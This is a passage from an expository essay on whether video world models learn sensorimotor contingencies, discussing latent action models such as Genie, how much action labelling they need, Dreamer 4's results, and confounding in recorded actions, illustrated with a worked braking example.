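A model could learn this law perfectly and still be unable to predict how a person's fingers will move. Buhrmann and colleagues imagine a person who squeezes a sponge until the resistance reaches a certain level, L, eases off until the pressure is slight, and then squeezes again. The fingers turn back when they have compressed the sponge by L/k. This rhythm is part of the person's sensorimotor habitat. Someone with a higher L would squeeze the same sponge further, but the law does not include L.

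The rhythm becomes a coordination if the person uses it to sort sponges. A small compression at the turning point means the sponge is hard, and a large one means it is soft. Squeezing every sponge by the same distance and noticing the pressure would also work, but stroking the surface would not, however regular the strokes. Strategy involves choosing between ways that work. A worker with thousands of sponges to sort might squeeze each one once to save time, or several times to get a more reliable estimate.

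Buhrmann and colleagues also built a simulated agent to test their definitions. The agent moves along a circular track and senses how close it is to a bell-shaped bump beside the track. It has to approach the peak of narrow bumps and move away from wide ones. Because the bumps vary in height and position, the agent can't tell the width from a single reading and has to explore, like a blind person feeling a shape with the tip of a cane. Its controller receives the rate at which the reading changes. One neuron, which feeds back into itself, processes this signal and drives a motor neuron that sets the agent's velocity. The researchers used artificial evolution to find the settings for these neurons.

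In this world one can write down the whole sensorimotor environment. For a bump of height h and width w, centred at zero, an agent at position p with velocity v receives the slope of the bump times its velocity:

s = −v × (hp/w²) × exp(−p²/2w²).

The signal is strongest at p = w and p = −w, where the bump is steepest, and doubling the width halves its maximum strength. A model trained on the agent's positions, velocities and readings could learn this function and predict what the agent would sense if it moved in either direction from anywhere on the track.

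Explaining what the agent does requires looking at its controller, not just the function. At a narrow bump, the agent arrives at a constant speed, starts to swing back and forth, and settles near the peak with smaller swings. At a wide bump, it arrives the same way but then moves off. For any fixed input, the controller settles at a velocity of about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other, and for some inputs it can settle at either. Neither velocity is zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by switching between them. Its approach carries it far enough to start switching at a narrow bump but not at a wide one, where it settles permanently at one of the two velocities.

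A variation on this agent shows most clearly that the sensorimotor environment does not determine behaviour. The formula for s gives the same result if both p and v change sign. From this symmetry, Buhrmann and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed, that an agent with a reversed motor signal would still tell the bumps apart but would scan them from the opposite side of the peak. The two agents take different paths through the same sensorimotor environment, and a perfect predictor of s would be equally accurate for both.

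However, the laws do narrow the possibilities. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) simulated robots whose controllers tend to reinforce whatever the robot has been doing. Each robot developed several habits. Those formed with a visual sensor resembled one another more than they resembled those formed with an auditory sensor.

A video predictor has a model of g without a habitat, and the bump-finding agent shows that the reverse is also possible. The agent has a habitat and coordinations, but Buhrmann and colleagues found nothing in it that represented the contingencies it was using. Because it has only two neurons and one easy task, it tells us little about whether animals can manage without predictions.

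Whether a predictor needs a habitat depends on which theory of perception you hold. Buhrmann and colleagues contrast the sensorimotor approach with ecological psychology, James Gibson's theory that animals directly pick up patterns that stay constant as they move. On their reading, ecological psychology treats the source of the movements as irrelevant, so the sensorimotor environment would be enough. They disagree, because the sensorimotor environment alone cannot explain why we squeeze sponges and stroke tabletops instead of the reverse.

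### A camera pans past a landmark

A camera films a blank wall with one dark spot. Panning left shifts the spot one step to the right in the picture, and panning right shifts it one step to the left. The operator pans left in 70% of the footage and right in the other 30%. As at the corridor junction, a passive model can only predict a 70/30 mixture of the two shifts, while an action-conditioned model, which receives the pan as input, predicts the correct shift each time.

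Now suppose the spot is a beetle. The camera stays still half the time and otherwise pans as before, so it pans left in 35% of steps and right in 15%. The beetle stays put while the camera pans, but in a fifth of the steps when the camera is still, it walks one step to the right. The best predictions are then as follows.

| What the model receives | Spot shifts right | Spot stays | Spot shifts left |
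|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frames only | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Earlier frames and "pan left" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier frames and "pan right" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Earlier frames and "stay still" | 20% | 80% | 0% |

When the spot shifts right, the frames look the same whether the camera panned or the beetle walked. The passive model can at best supply the odds, which are 35 to 10 in favour of the camera. With the action-conditioned model, one can work out the cause by taking the shift that the camera's movement accounts for and subtracting it from the shift in the picture. If the action was "stay still", the camera accounts for none of the shift, so the beetle must have moved. (This would go wrong if the operator had been panning to follow the beetle, because the footage would then suggest that panning has no effect.)

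Physiologists call sensory change caused by an animal's own movement reafference, and change that comes from outside exafference. You can notice the difference by closing one eye and gently pressing the side of the other through the eyelid. The scene appears to jump, although it seems steady when you move the eye normally. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to predict the shift and discount it, and that a push with the finger involves no such command. A video model's action input is comparable to this copy.

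The action input alone does not separate reafference from exafference, though. Someone or something also has to compare the model's prediction with what the camera then records. Training includes this comparison, but uses the error only to adjust the network's weights. A robot with a world model could keep comparing predictions with its camera's frames while it works. A game session on GameNGen has no outside frames for comparison, because the model generates everything on the screen. If a monster walks across the view while the player stands still, that is exafference for the player, but the model generates those frames in the same way as any others. Reafference also refers to an animal's own movement, whereas the panning model receives a record of what the operator did.

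The blank wall makes the task harder for the passive model than ordinary footage would. On a brick wall, a pan shifts all the bricks in the image, while a beetle walking across the wall changes only its own position. A passive model could learn to distinguish these cases using two successive frames. It could also use the camera's recent movement to predict its next one. If the operator keeps panning in the same direction 95% of the time, a model that has just inferred a leftward pan can expect another with 95% confidence, however common each direction is overall.

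This reply works when the camera moves steadily and the background is visible. It fails when the operator changes direction, unless earlier frames contain a sign of the change. It also fails when the background is ambiguous, as when passengers in a stationary train feel that they are moving because the train alongside has pulled out. Even a model that correctly infers the camera's past movement has no input for the next movement, so it may have learned the contingency but provide no way to use it.

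### Contingencies as predictive models

Roboticists described sensorimotor contingencies as predictive models before interactive video generators existed. Laflaquière and colleagues write S = φ_E(M), where S is the robot's sensory state, M its motor state and E the state of the environment, which the robot cannot observe directly. This is s = g(m) with the environment added as a subscript. Their robots learn probabilities such as P(Sⱼ | ΔM, Sᵢ), the chance of going from sensory state Sᵢ to Sⱼ after a motor change ΔM. An action-conditioned video model estimates the same kind of quantity, but conditions on a stretch of video instead of the single state Sᵢ.

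One of their simulations deals with the beetle problem in another form. An agent turns a distance sensor towards a wall, which can be in any of 15 positions and sometimes moves. The agent moves at random and records its combined motor and sensory states. The learning program groups these states into 430 clusters, counts how often each cluster follows another, and looks for sets of clusters with frequent transitions among them. It finds one set for each position of the wall, although nothing in the program specifies that there is a wall. The agent can move between states within a set but cannot move to a different set, so it can treat a jump between sets as an external change.

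The method works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does. Otherwise, transitions within a set are no more frequent than jumps between sets, and the pattern disappears. Laflaquière and colleagues remark that if the wall never moves, the agent has no reason to suppose that an environment exists, because it can predict and control everything it senses.

Another of their simulations recovers O'Regan and Noë's distinction between rules of the eye and rules of objects. A small camera with four receptive fields makes random jumps over scenes of white squares on a black background. The transition table shows that a pattern in one field tends to turn up in the neighbouring field after the corresponding jump, which comes from the camera, and that a vertical edge tends to be followed by a vertical edge when the camera jumps up or down, which comes from the squares. When the researchers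 replaced the squares with random noise, only the regularities due to the camera remained.

These agents moved themselves, but at random and for no purpose. The wall program analyses stored transitions, so it should produce the same table from a log of another agent's movements if both agents had the same body and surroundings. This supports the view that a model can learn a sensorimotor environment from another agent's data. But the evidence comes from toy worlds with a few motors and a few hundred states, and does not show that the same holds for a house full of people.

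The timing of changes in the world does seem to matter. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) draws on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that we get our concept of space from changes we can compensate for by moving. For example, if an object moves one metre away, you can cancel the change in what you see by walking one metre towards it, but no movement will cancel a change in the object's colour.

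Their network receives the current motor state, the current sensory state and the next motor state, and predicts the next sensory state. They reasoned that what it learns about space should depend on how the data came about:

- If the surroundings move during each of the agent's movements, the data contain no consistent spatial structure.
- If the surroundings never move, the network can learn which motor states put the sensor in nearby places.
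- If the surroundings stay still during each movement but shift between movements, the network can also learn how far apart those places are, because it meets the same sensory change from different starting points.

They report that an agent can learn the layout and regular spacing of its sensor's positions from prediction alone. This suggests that video models would learn more about space from varied footage of mostly stationary scenes than from footage in which everything moves at once.

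A table of probabilities is not enough to tell which kind of contingency it describes, because that depends on what determined the robot's movements. Buhrmann and colleagues discuss a study by Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel, who defined contingencies as probabilities of moving between sensed situations, given the robot's actions. Their robot was acting on its own sensory input, so Buhrmann and colleagues regard these probabilities as slices through a sensorimotor habitat. In another study, researchers drove the legs of a four-legged robot from outside and measured how its sensors responded on different floors. Buhrmann and colleagues count the result as a sensorimotor environment, although the mathematics can look much the same in both cases.

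The two groups disagree about what perception requires. Laflaquière and colleagues hold that an agent perceives only if it uses the predicted outcomes of its actions to choose among them, and that an agent which responds directly to its input merely reacts. They mention robots with artificially evolved networks as an example of such a reactive agent. The bump-finding agent is also of this type, but Buhrmann and colleagues think it casts doubt on the need for stored knowledge of contingencies. On both accounts, though, perception involves an agent that acts, so a predictor that only answers queries would not perceive.

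### What pictures without actions leave open

A mathematical result appears to show that some contingencies are impossible to learn without actions. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, consider symmetries, which are transformations that change one property of the world and leave the others alone, such as moving an object sideways without moving it up or down. They want a model's internal code to reflect these transformations. For every transformation T of the world there should be a matching operation T′ on the code, such that

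code(T(w)) = T′(code(w))

for every state w of the world. In other words, one gets the same result by changing the world and then encoding it as by encoding it first and then changing the code. This is close to what a sensorimotor theorist would ask for, since T′ describes what a movement does to the agent's sensory state.

Their theorem shows that a collection of unordered still images cannot determine T′. For example, suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and an action, "next", changes its colour. In one world, "next" turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, it turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. Both worlds yield the same pictures, but in the first T′ must map the code for red to the code for green, which is wrong in the second. Only transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation, can distinguish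 the two worlds.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested this on a circle that moves around a small screen and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. A network trained on still images learned a code for the circle's position, but the code did not specify how the four possible moves would change that position. The researchers then trained a network on 15,000 transitions, giving each move its own learned matrix that multiplies the code for one frame to predict the code for the next. The matrices came very close to the theoretically correct ones, in which every move is a rotation. A rotation suits this world because enough moves to the right bring the circle back to where it started. They had built some of this structure into the network, including the separation between horizontal and vertical moves. Without that separation, the network still learned what each move did,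 but its code mixed the two directions.

*Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) relaxes such assumptions. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model learns a code of this kind if it minimises both the error in predicting its own code two steps ahead and the error in reconstructing the observations.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues say in their paper's title that this learning requires interaction, but they mean only that the training set contains transitions. A learner could read these from a file, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it must choose the actions itself. The theorem also doesn't directly cover passive video models, which train on frames in order. If the only action in the colour example is "next", the order of the frames shows which colour follows which. If "next" and "previous" occur equally often, each colour is followed by each of the other two half the time, and videos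 from the two worlds are statistically identical. A passive model could then discover that there are two opposite ways to go round the colours, but not which of them is called "next".

Action labels are not always necessary. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2020) first confirmed on the moving circle that six standard networks trained without actions had not acquired the right structure. The relative error in predicting the effect of a move in these networks' codes ranged from 0.16 to 0.61, compared with 0.05 for the network trained on labelled transitions. The paper then introduced a method that estimates which move took place from the frames before and after it. Without action labels, this method learned four independent symmetries directly from pixels.

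Painter and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes recover the structure of actions from their effects, but they used simple scenes in which actions caused every change between frames. In ordinary video, a beetle may be walking while the camera pans, and a model without action labels has to work out which part of the change to count as the action.

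## Can a model learn what actions do from video with no recorded actions?

Most video, such as a phone clip of a walk through a market, shows how the view changed but doesn't record how the person filming moved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Pretraining Data for World Models*, avoid this problem by making their own footage. Their software steers virtual characters through 429 game scenes and logs the key press behind every frame. It has produced 2,691 hours of high-definition video and 6,076 hours at a lower resolution.

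The alternative is to infer a stand-in for the action, called a latent action, from the frames, as Painter and colleagues did in their simple scenes. This lets models train on far more video, but it also raises the question of what the latent action represents.

### How the first Genie learned its controls

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a scene viewed from the side. They collected over 200,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet and kept 30,000 hours after filtering. The clips had a low resolution (160 by 90 pixels), ran at ten frames per second, and included no record of the players' key presses. Genie has three parts.

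Like WHAM's, the video tokeniser turns frames into tokens, and its codebook has 1,024 entries. When it encodes a frame, it also takes in earlier frames, so the frame's tokens can carry information about motion.

The latent action model consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame. It produces a list of numbers, which the model replaces with one of the eight entries in a second codebook. The decoder receives the earlier frames and the chosen entry, and predicts the next frame. The entry is its only source of information about that frame beyond what the earlier frames suggest.

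A choice among eight entries carries at most three bits, whereas one of these small frames contains 43,200 colour values. The encoder therefore can't pass the picture to the decoder and can at best indicate which of eight kinds of change took place. If the character might run left, run right or jump, a code that distinguishes these will greatly reduce the decoder's error.

The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters. It predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the frames so far and the latent actions between them. During training, the program hides at least half of the input tokens on average, so the model learns to fill in missing parts of a frame.

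When someone plays, there is no next frame to look at, so Genie discards the latent action model's encoder and decoder and keeps only its codebook of eight actions. The player supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model looks up the corresponding code and generates the next frame, and then the player picks again. Genie ran at about one frame per second and used only 16 frames of context, both well short of later models in the series.

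Players don't know at first what the eight numbers do. Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller, and report that each number kept its meaning from one starting picture to the next. The player is like O'Regan and Noë's engineers, who must work out what their controls do after a sea monster mixes up the connections to their underwater vessel.

To measure how much the codes affect the picture, the researchers inferred the codes from a real clip and regenerated it. They then did the same with random codes and compared both results with the real clip at the fourth frame:

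ΔPSNR = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred codes) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random codes).

A version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels on platform games, and one with a billion parameters scored 2.07 on videos of robot arms. These scores mean that random codes made the squared error roughly 55 to 60% larger. The codes clearly affect what appears on screen, but the score would also be positive if some of them represented changes that no action caused, such as drifting clouds.

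### What a latent action stands for

Genie's latent action model follows a method from *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023). One network infers a code from two successive frames, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Schmidt and Jiang hypothesized that heavy compression would produce codes whose structure closely matches that of the real actions. They acknowledged that one code might correspond to different actions in different situations.

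The hypothesis is reasonable for platform games, where the player's movement causes much of the change on the screen. It is less reasonable for the camera and the beetle on the blank wall, where a pan and a walk can produce identical frames. The model will give both events the same code, and a larger codebook would not help. On a brick wall the two events look different, but a pan changes almost every pixel and a walking beetle changes only a few. If there are too few codes for both, the model will use them for the camera's movement. With a fixed camera and a robot arm working in front of a busy street, it might use them for the traffic instead of the arm.

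Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked this out exactly for a simplified model. They describe the next observation as

o′ = o + q + ε,

where o is the current observation, q is the change due to the agent's action and ε is the change due to everything else. Both networks are linear, and the code is a short list of numbers. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current observation, training such a model amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The lowest possible loss is the total variance of the directions that did not fit into the code.

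Suppose the code has room for only one number, the agent's movement contributes a variance of 1, and a passer-by contributes 4. The code with the lowest loss describes the passer-by, because that leaves a loss of 1 instead of the 4 left by encoding the agent.

Simulations agreed with the mathematics. The agent's action and the actions of others in the scene each had eight dimensions. When the others' effect was half as strong as the agent's, a code of eight numbers captured the agent's action. When it was twice as strong, the code captured the others' actions first, and no code of any length captured the agent's action without also capturing theirs. Independent noise in every number, such as the grain in a dark photograph, did little harm.

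What the code contains also depends on the behaviour policy. If every player jumps on reaching a pit, the second network can predict the jump from the picture, so the code doesn't need to include it. Zhang and colleagues found that the more predictable the actions were, the less information the code contained about them. A latent action is therefore closer to the unpredictable part of a change than to the action that caused it. This complicates the sensorimotor question, because a jump changes the view in the same way whether or not it was predictable.

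Deep networks have shown the same weakness as the linear model in tests. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) used four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk, with 5,000 recorded sequences for each. One version of the data had a plain background, while the other had videos playing behind the body, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. The researchers trained latent action models on both versions, then trained a linear formula to recover the real actions from the models' codes.

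Schmidt and Jiang's method did much worse with the distractions. Removing the codebook, so that codes could take any value, helped a lot on the plain data but made almost no difference on the distracting data. Nikulin and colleagues then redesigned the model, partly by enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, and improved the recovery of real actions eightfold. This works against the original idea, because a code that large can describe nearly everything that happened, so it contains the background video along with the real action. Agents that learned to imitate these codes still performed poorly.

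Training the code to also predict the real action in about 2.5% of the sequences helped most. Performance rose 4.2 times on average, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the performance of an agent that learned by imitation from fully labelled data. Even then, the model's internal features retained enough information to reconstruct the background, which a network trained only to identify the real action from pairs of frames had discarded.

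### Copying, moving and turning the head

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found that codes can also carry the appearance of the next frame. They used pairs of videos that show two different robots making the same movement. They inferred a code from a current frame with robot A and a next frame with robot B, then had the model continue from the frame with robot A.

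The result looked like robot B, although it should have shown robot A in its new position if the code described only the movement. Compared with robot A's real next frame, the picture scored 7.3 decibels below the model's ordinary prediction for A, but compared with robot B's, it scored only 1.9 decibels below the ordinary prediction for B. The test is harsh, because robots do not change bodies between frames in normal footage and a code that includes such a change is doing what training rewarded. But it shows that the code could carry information about appearance. Nikulin and colleagues had seen no sign of such copying in their own models, so the copying may depend on the model's design.

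Lee and colleagues also proved that, in the linear model, the code with the lowest loss always contains some information about the surroundings in the next frame, if those surroundings vary enough. One remedy is to infer the code from one twin and use it to predict the other, so that only information the twins share is useful. Another is to train the model to predict the real action, or an estimate of how each part of the image moves, from the code. Both remedies worked in a small grid world with a moving square and a row of random pixels. As the random row grew brighter, the codes from ordinary training described more of it, but the codes from training with either remedy did not.

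Other recent work is more favourable. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), a code inferred from one video could drive a different body in a different scene. For example, a robot hand repeated a human movement. Mixing the codes of a still clip and a moving one produced a movement that went part of the way. However, an image generator made the new scenes from the original video's first frame, so they probably shared much of its layout. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) searched for the nearest codes in other videos and found clips with similar hand movements against quite different backgrounds. It clustered codes only from the clips with the most motion, where actions are easiest to pick out.

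These findings are compatible with Lee's, because a code can describe the movement well enough to transfer it and still contain some information about the scene. The footage also strongly affects what a code describes. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on varied everyday video, which has no single body whose actions the codes could describe. The codes mostly became tied to places in the picture, relative to the camera.

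Lee and colleagues note that codes learned from head-mounted camera footage tend to describe the camera's motion instead of what the hands do to objects. Roboticists treat this as a fault. *EgoLAM* (2026) corrects it by giving the predictor the camera's motion separately and training the encoder against a second network that tries to recover that motion from the code. On the sensorimotor theory, however, turning the head is one of the most important things a perceiver does. A code for head turns would cover the rules of the visual apparatus, so it may capture the contingency a sensorimotor theorist is looking for, even though it is noise to someone who wants to control a robot's hand.

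Even a code that perfectly tracked the wearer's movements would differ from a motor command, because it would leave out failed attempts to move. When a Doom player walks into a wall, a model trained with recorded key presses can learn that "forward" has no effect there. A latent action model gets only two identical frames, so it will tend to infer the code for no change, as it would if the player had pressed nothing.

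The first Genie shows that a latent action model can learn more than a summary of the change it has just seen. In one generated landscape, a single code moved the foreground furthest, the middle distance less and the background only slightly, as happens when a real viewpoint shifts. Three bits can't specify how far each layer should move in a picture the model has never seen, so the dynamics model must have learned this from unlabelled video.

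### How many labels does it take?

Passive video may be enough for a model to learn most of how movements change the view, with action labels needed only to make that knowledge available to a user. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the code describe the agent's action despite strong interference. Genie's results also support this idea. Bruce and colleagues used its latent action model, unchanged, to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a game it had almost certainly never encountered. They trained a policy to choose latent actions, and then a separate mapping to turn these into real key presses. With just 200 labelled examples for the mapping, the policy performed as well as one trained entirely on real key presses. The mapping did not use the current picture, so each code must have meant much the same thing wherever it occurred.

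In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested the idea more directly with Dreamer 4, a world model of the building and exploration game Minecraft. They had 2,541 hours of recorded play with keyboard and mouse actions. They trained every version of the model on all the video but withheld the actions for most of it. In place of each missing action, the model received the same learned code, which in effect meant "unknown".

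They then gave each model held-out footage and the real actions, and compared the next 16 frames it generated with the real ones. They scored the frames with PSNR and with SSIM, which measures how well local patterns in two images match. On their scale, 0% is the score of a model that had no action labels, and 100% is the score of one that had them all.

| Hours of video with actions | Share of all footage | PSNR | SSIM |
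|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have. Hafner and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video.

In another experiment, Dreamer 4 trained on video of all three Minecraft dimensions but received actions only for the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is full of lava and red rock, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. In those two dimensions, the model still achieved 76% of the gain in PSNR and 80% of the gain in SSIM that full action labels would have brought. An earlier version that had never seen Nether video did poorly there. The model seems to have learned what the Nether looks like from passive video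 and what the keys do from the Overworld, and combined the two.

These results don't show how much the unlabelled video contributed to the figures in the table, because every model trained on all 2,541 hours of it. There is no comparison with a model trained on only the 100 labelled hours. Such a model might do fairly well, since Stevenson and colleagues built a playable simulator of one game character from 28 hours.

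The measures also favour actions that change the whole picture. In Minecraft, turning the head shifts every pixel, while placing a torch changes a small patch. A model could have learned to turn and walk from 100 hours of labels and still be unreliable with rarer actions, with little effect on its scores. Oh and colleagues had the same problem with Atari games.

Developers who adapt already trained video generators also rely on what passive training has taught them. Liu and colleagues explain that to make such a generator interactive, developers must make each frame depend only on earlier frames and give the network an input for actions. Vid2World adapts a video generator in this way, while AdaWorld includes latent actions from unlabelled video in the model's initial training. Adapting generators this way shows that passive training is a useful start, but not how much of the link between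 movement and view the generator had already learned.

### Do labels reveal the link or create it?

On one view, labels reveal knowledge the model already has. A good passive model can already generate both views at the corridor junction. It only lacks a way to select between them, and that takes very little information. If a model distinguishes eight kinds of change and there are eight keys, there are 40,320 ways to match them up. Picking out the right one takes about 15 bits, less than it takes to store two letters of ordinary computer text. This would explain why a few hours of labels help so much.

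The calculation assumes that the eight kinds of change are already sorted, so that "turning right" at a junction and "turning right" in a forest count as the same change. A passive model that only predicts possible futures doesn't have to group them this way. Genie does group them without labels, at least in platform games. But the studies of distractors suggest that when the camera and the scene both move, the grouping will often be wrong. In those cases, labels have to correct the grouping as well as name the groups.

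The opposing view is that labels create the link between actions and sensory changes that the sensorimotor theory is about, because a passive model doesn't represent actions as distinct from changes. The failed step into the wall supports this view, because no amount of unlabelled video of a stationary player shows which key the player was pressing.

The link between actions and their effects can be important even though it takes so few labels to learn, as the example of the engineers exploring the Titanic shows. After the monster tampers with the cable, they still know what a wreck looks like from every side and how a picture changes when a camera turns. They have lost only the knowledge of which lever does what, which they could write on a sheet of paper, but without it they are no longer attuned.

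The two readings are partly compatible, and Zhu treats passive video and recordings with actions as complementary sources of knowledge. Dreamer 4's results in the Nether suggest that the model learned most of the visual content from passive video and learned how that content connects to the keys from labels. The readings differ on which of these counts as sensorimotor knowledge, and on O'Regan and Noë's definition it is the connection to the keys.

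To test how much of that connection a model has before it receives any labels, one could freeze a model trained only on video and train a small network to translate real actions into inputs the model already accepts. Garrido and colleagues came close to this. They trained a controller to convert known actions into the latent actions of their world model. The world model then solved planning tasks about as well as models trained on real actions, so the translation was nearly all it had been missing for those tasks. But it had learned to respond to latent actions from the beginning, so the result shows what latent actions can contribute, but not whether an ordinary video generator, which has never had such an input, would do as well.

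## Can a model learn the effects of actions it never chose?

A log of key presses or pedal movements records what someone did, but not why. Drivers brake because of something they have seen, and the camera may record that same thing next. A model trained on their driving can then mistake braking for the cause of an event that would have happened anyway.

### How braking comes to summon obstacles

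Suppose a dashboard camera has a narrow view, and the driver can see more of the street than it does. In 20% of the recorded clips, a hazard such as a child on a bicycle is approaching from just outside the frame. The driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard and 0.1 if there isn't. A moment later, the hazard comes into view whether or not the driver braked. In 1,000 clips, the numbers would typically come out like this:

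| | Driver brakes | Driver doesn't brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard outside the frame | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No hazard | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A hazard appears in 180 of the 260 clips with braking (69%) and in 20 of the 740 clips without it (3%). An action-conditioned model will learn these rates, which correctly predict the footage. But a user who brakes at random should see a hazard only 20% of the time, the rate across all the clips, because their choice doesn't depend on what is in the street. The model will show them one 69% of the time. It has learned that braking causes hazards, so a planner that used it to avoid obstacles would not brake.

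Setting an action from outside, whatever would normally have caused it, is an intervention, written do(a). If h stands for whether there is a hazard and o for what the camera sees next, the two figures come from

P(o | a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × P(o | h, a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σₕ P(h) × P(o | h, a).

The formulas differ only in the first factor. Seeing a driver brake is evidence of a hazard, so P(h | a) is 69%. If the car is forced to brake, the braking is not evidence of a hazard, and the probability of one stays at P(h), or 20%. A confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the action and what follows, as the hazard does here.

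Even a million clips of the same kind would give the same 69%. Adding clips with random braking would help, but only if the model can distinguish them from the rest. If a coin toss decided whether to brake in half the clips, and the training program mixed those clips with the others without labels, the model would still put the probability of a hazard after braking at 37%.

In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) describe a case where such an error is dangerous. An agent can reach its goal by a short corridor next to lava or by a longer, safe route. Wind blows through the corridor, and in a bad wind a step forward ends in the lava. The expert can sense the wind and steps forward only when it is favourable, so in the recordings a step forward never leads into the lava. The learner's data do not include the wind,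 so the learner overvalues the short route and takes it whatever the wind.

In general, we cannot work out the effect of an action from confounded data, because different worlds can produce the same recordings. We can only set limits on the effect, and Huang and colleagues start from limits due to the economist Charles Manski. In the braking example, the driver braked in 26% of clips, and 18% of all clips showed braking followed by a hazard. Since nobody knows what braking would have led to in the other 74%, forced braking could be followed by a hazard anywhere from 18% to 92% of the time. The same reasoning gives a range of 2% to 28% for not braking. Both ranges contain the true figure of 20%, but they are too wide to settle whether braking makes hazards more likely, less likely or neither.

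Narrowing the limits takes further assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar places have similar results, and train their agent on pessimistic predictions consistent with the recordings. This agent reached its goal substantially more often than one trained by the standard method.

Another approach uses proxies, recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden factor. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of medical records in which doctors chose treatments partly from symptoms they never wrote down. Their method uses proxies to correct the estimated reward, which in a medical case might be the patient's recovery, but it does not correct the model's predictions of the next state. Those predictions still average over the hidden factor as it was distributed when the expert chose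 the actions. The next state corresponds to a video model's next frame, so the method does not correct the predictions that matter most for sensorimotor contingencies.

Confounding affects some contingencies more than others. Turning the camera shifts the view in the same way whatever made the operator turn. But people often turn towards a noise, so their footage shows more barking dogs and passing cars after a turn than it would if they turned at random. A model trained on this footage could learn correctly how the view shifts and still mispredict what comes into view. In O'Regan and Noë's terms, the rules of the visual apparatus are less exposed to confounding than expectations about objects. These rules can still be learned wrongly, as when the operator pans to follow a beetle across a blank wall.

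### When recorded actions are enough

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, state conditions under which a model can learn the effects of actions from recordings. If h is now the complete recorded history and s the next state, they prove that

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h, do(a))

for every combination of history and action that the data cover, given four assumptions:

- What followed an action in the recordings is what would have followed if someone had set the same action from outside.
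- Every action has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation.
- Intervening changes how the action comes about and leaves the rest of the world's workings alone.
- Once the history is known, nothing hidden influences both the action and its result.

Developers usually assume the first and third conditions hold. They could fail if, for example, a log records "brake" for both a gentle touch and an emergency stop. The other two concern coverage and confounding and depend on whoever produced the data.

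Suppose a robot pushes blocks whose friction the camera can't show. The proof depends on one step: if the operator knows no more about the friction than the recorded history reveals, the choice of push gives no further information about it. The model's uncertainty about friction, and therefore its prediction, is then the same whether the push was chosen by the operator or imposed from outside. So a hidden factor is harmless as long as it doesn't influence the choice. For example, the monster behind the door in Doom is a problem for a model only if the player somehow knows it is there.

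Now suppose the operator can feel the resistance through the controls and pushes heavy blocks harder. If nobody records what the operator felt, hard pushes may appear in the data to move blocks no further than gentle ones. Yang and colleagues list several remedies: trying actions at random, recording the extra information, making assumptions about proxies, or modelling the confounding explicitly.

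The proposition also requires the complete history, but GameNGen, for example, gets only about three seconds of it. A person playing Doom may remember an enemy they saw ten seconds ago and start shooting before it comes back into view. In a short history that leaves out the earlier sighting, the shooting would seem to make the enemy appear. This may be partly why shooting at nothing can produce an enemy in GameNGen, although poor coverage could equally explain it.

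Random key presses guarantee that nothing hidden influences the choice, but they don't guarantee coverage, as the weaker results of GameNGen's random-play version showed.

Even perfect data may not show whether a different action would have changed the outcome of a particular drive. Suppose 10% of drives end in a collision when the car is forced to brake, and 10% when it is forced to drive on. Braking might make no difference to any drive, or it might prevent a collision in 10% of drives and cause one in a different 10%. Yang and colleagues show that we cannot distinguish these cases from recordings, since each drive has only one outcome. Choosing the actions ourselves wouldn't help either, because a car cannot both brake and drive on at the same moment.

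### Experts who always do the same thing

Recordings can fail to teach a model the effect of an action even when nothing is hidden. If an expert always does the same thing in a given situation, the model can predict what comes next from the situation alone and ignore the action.

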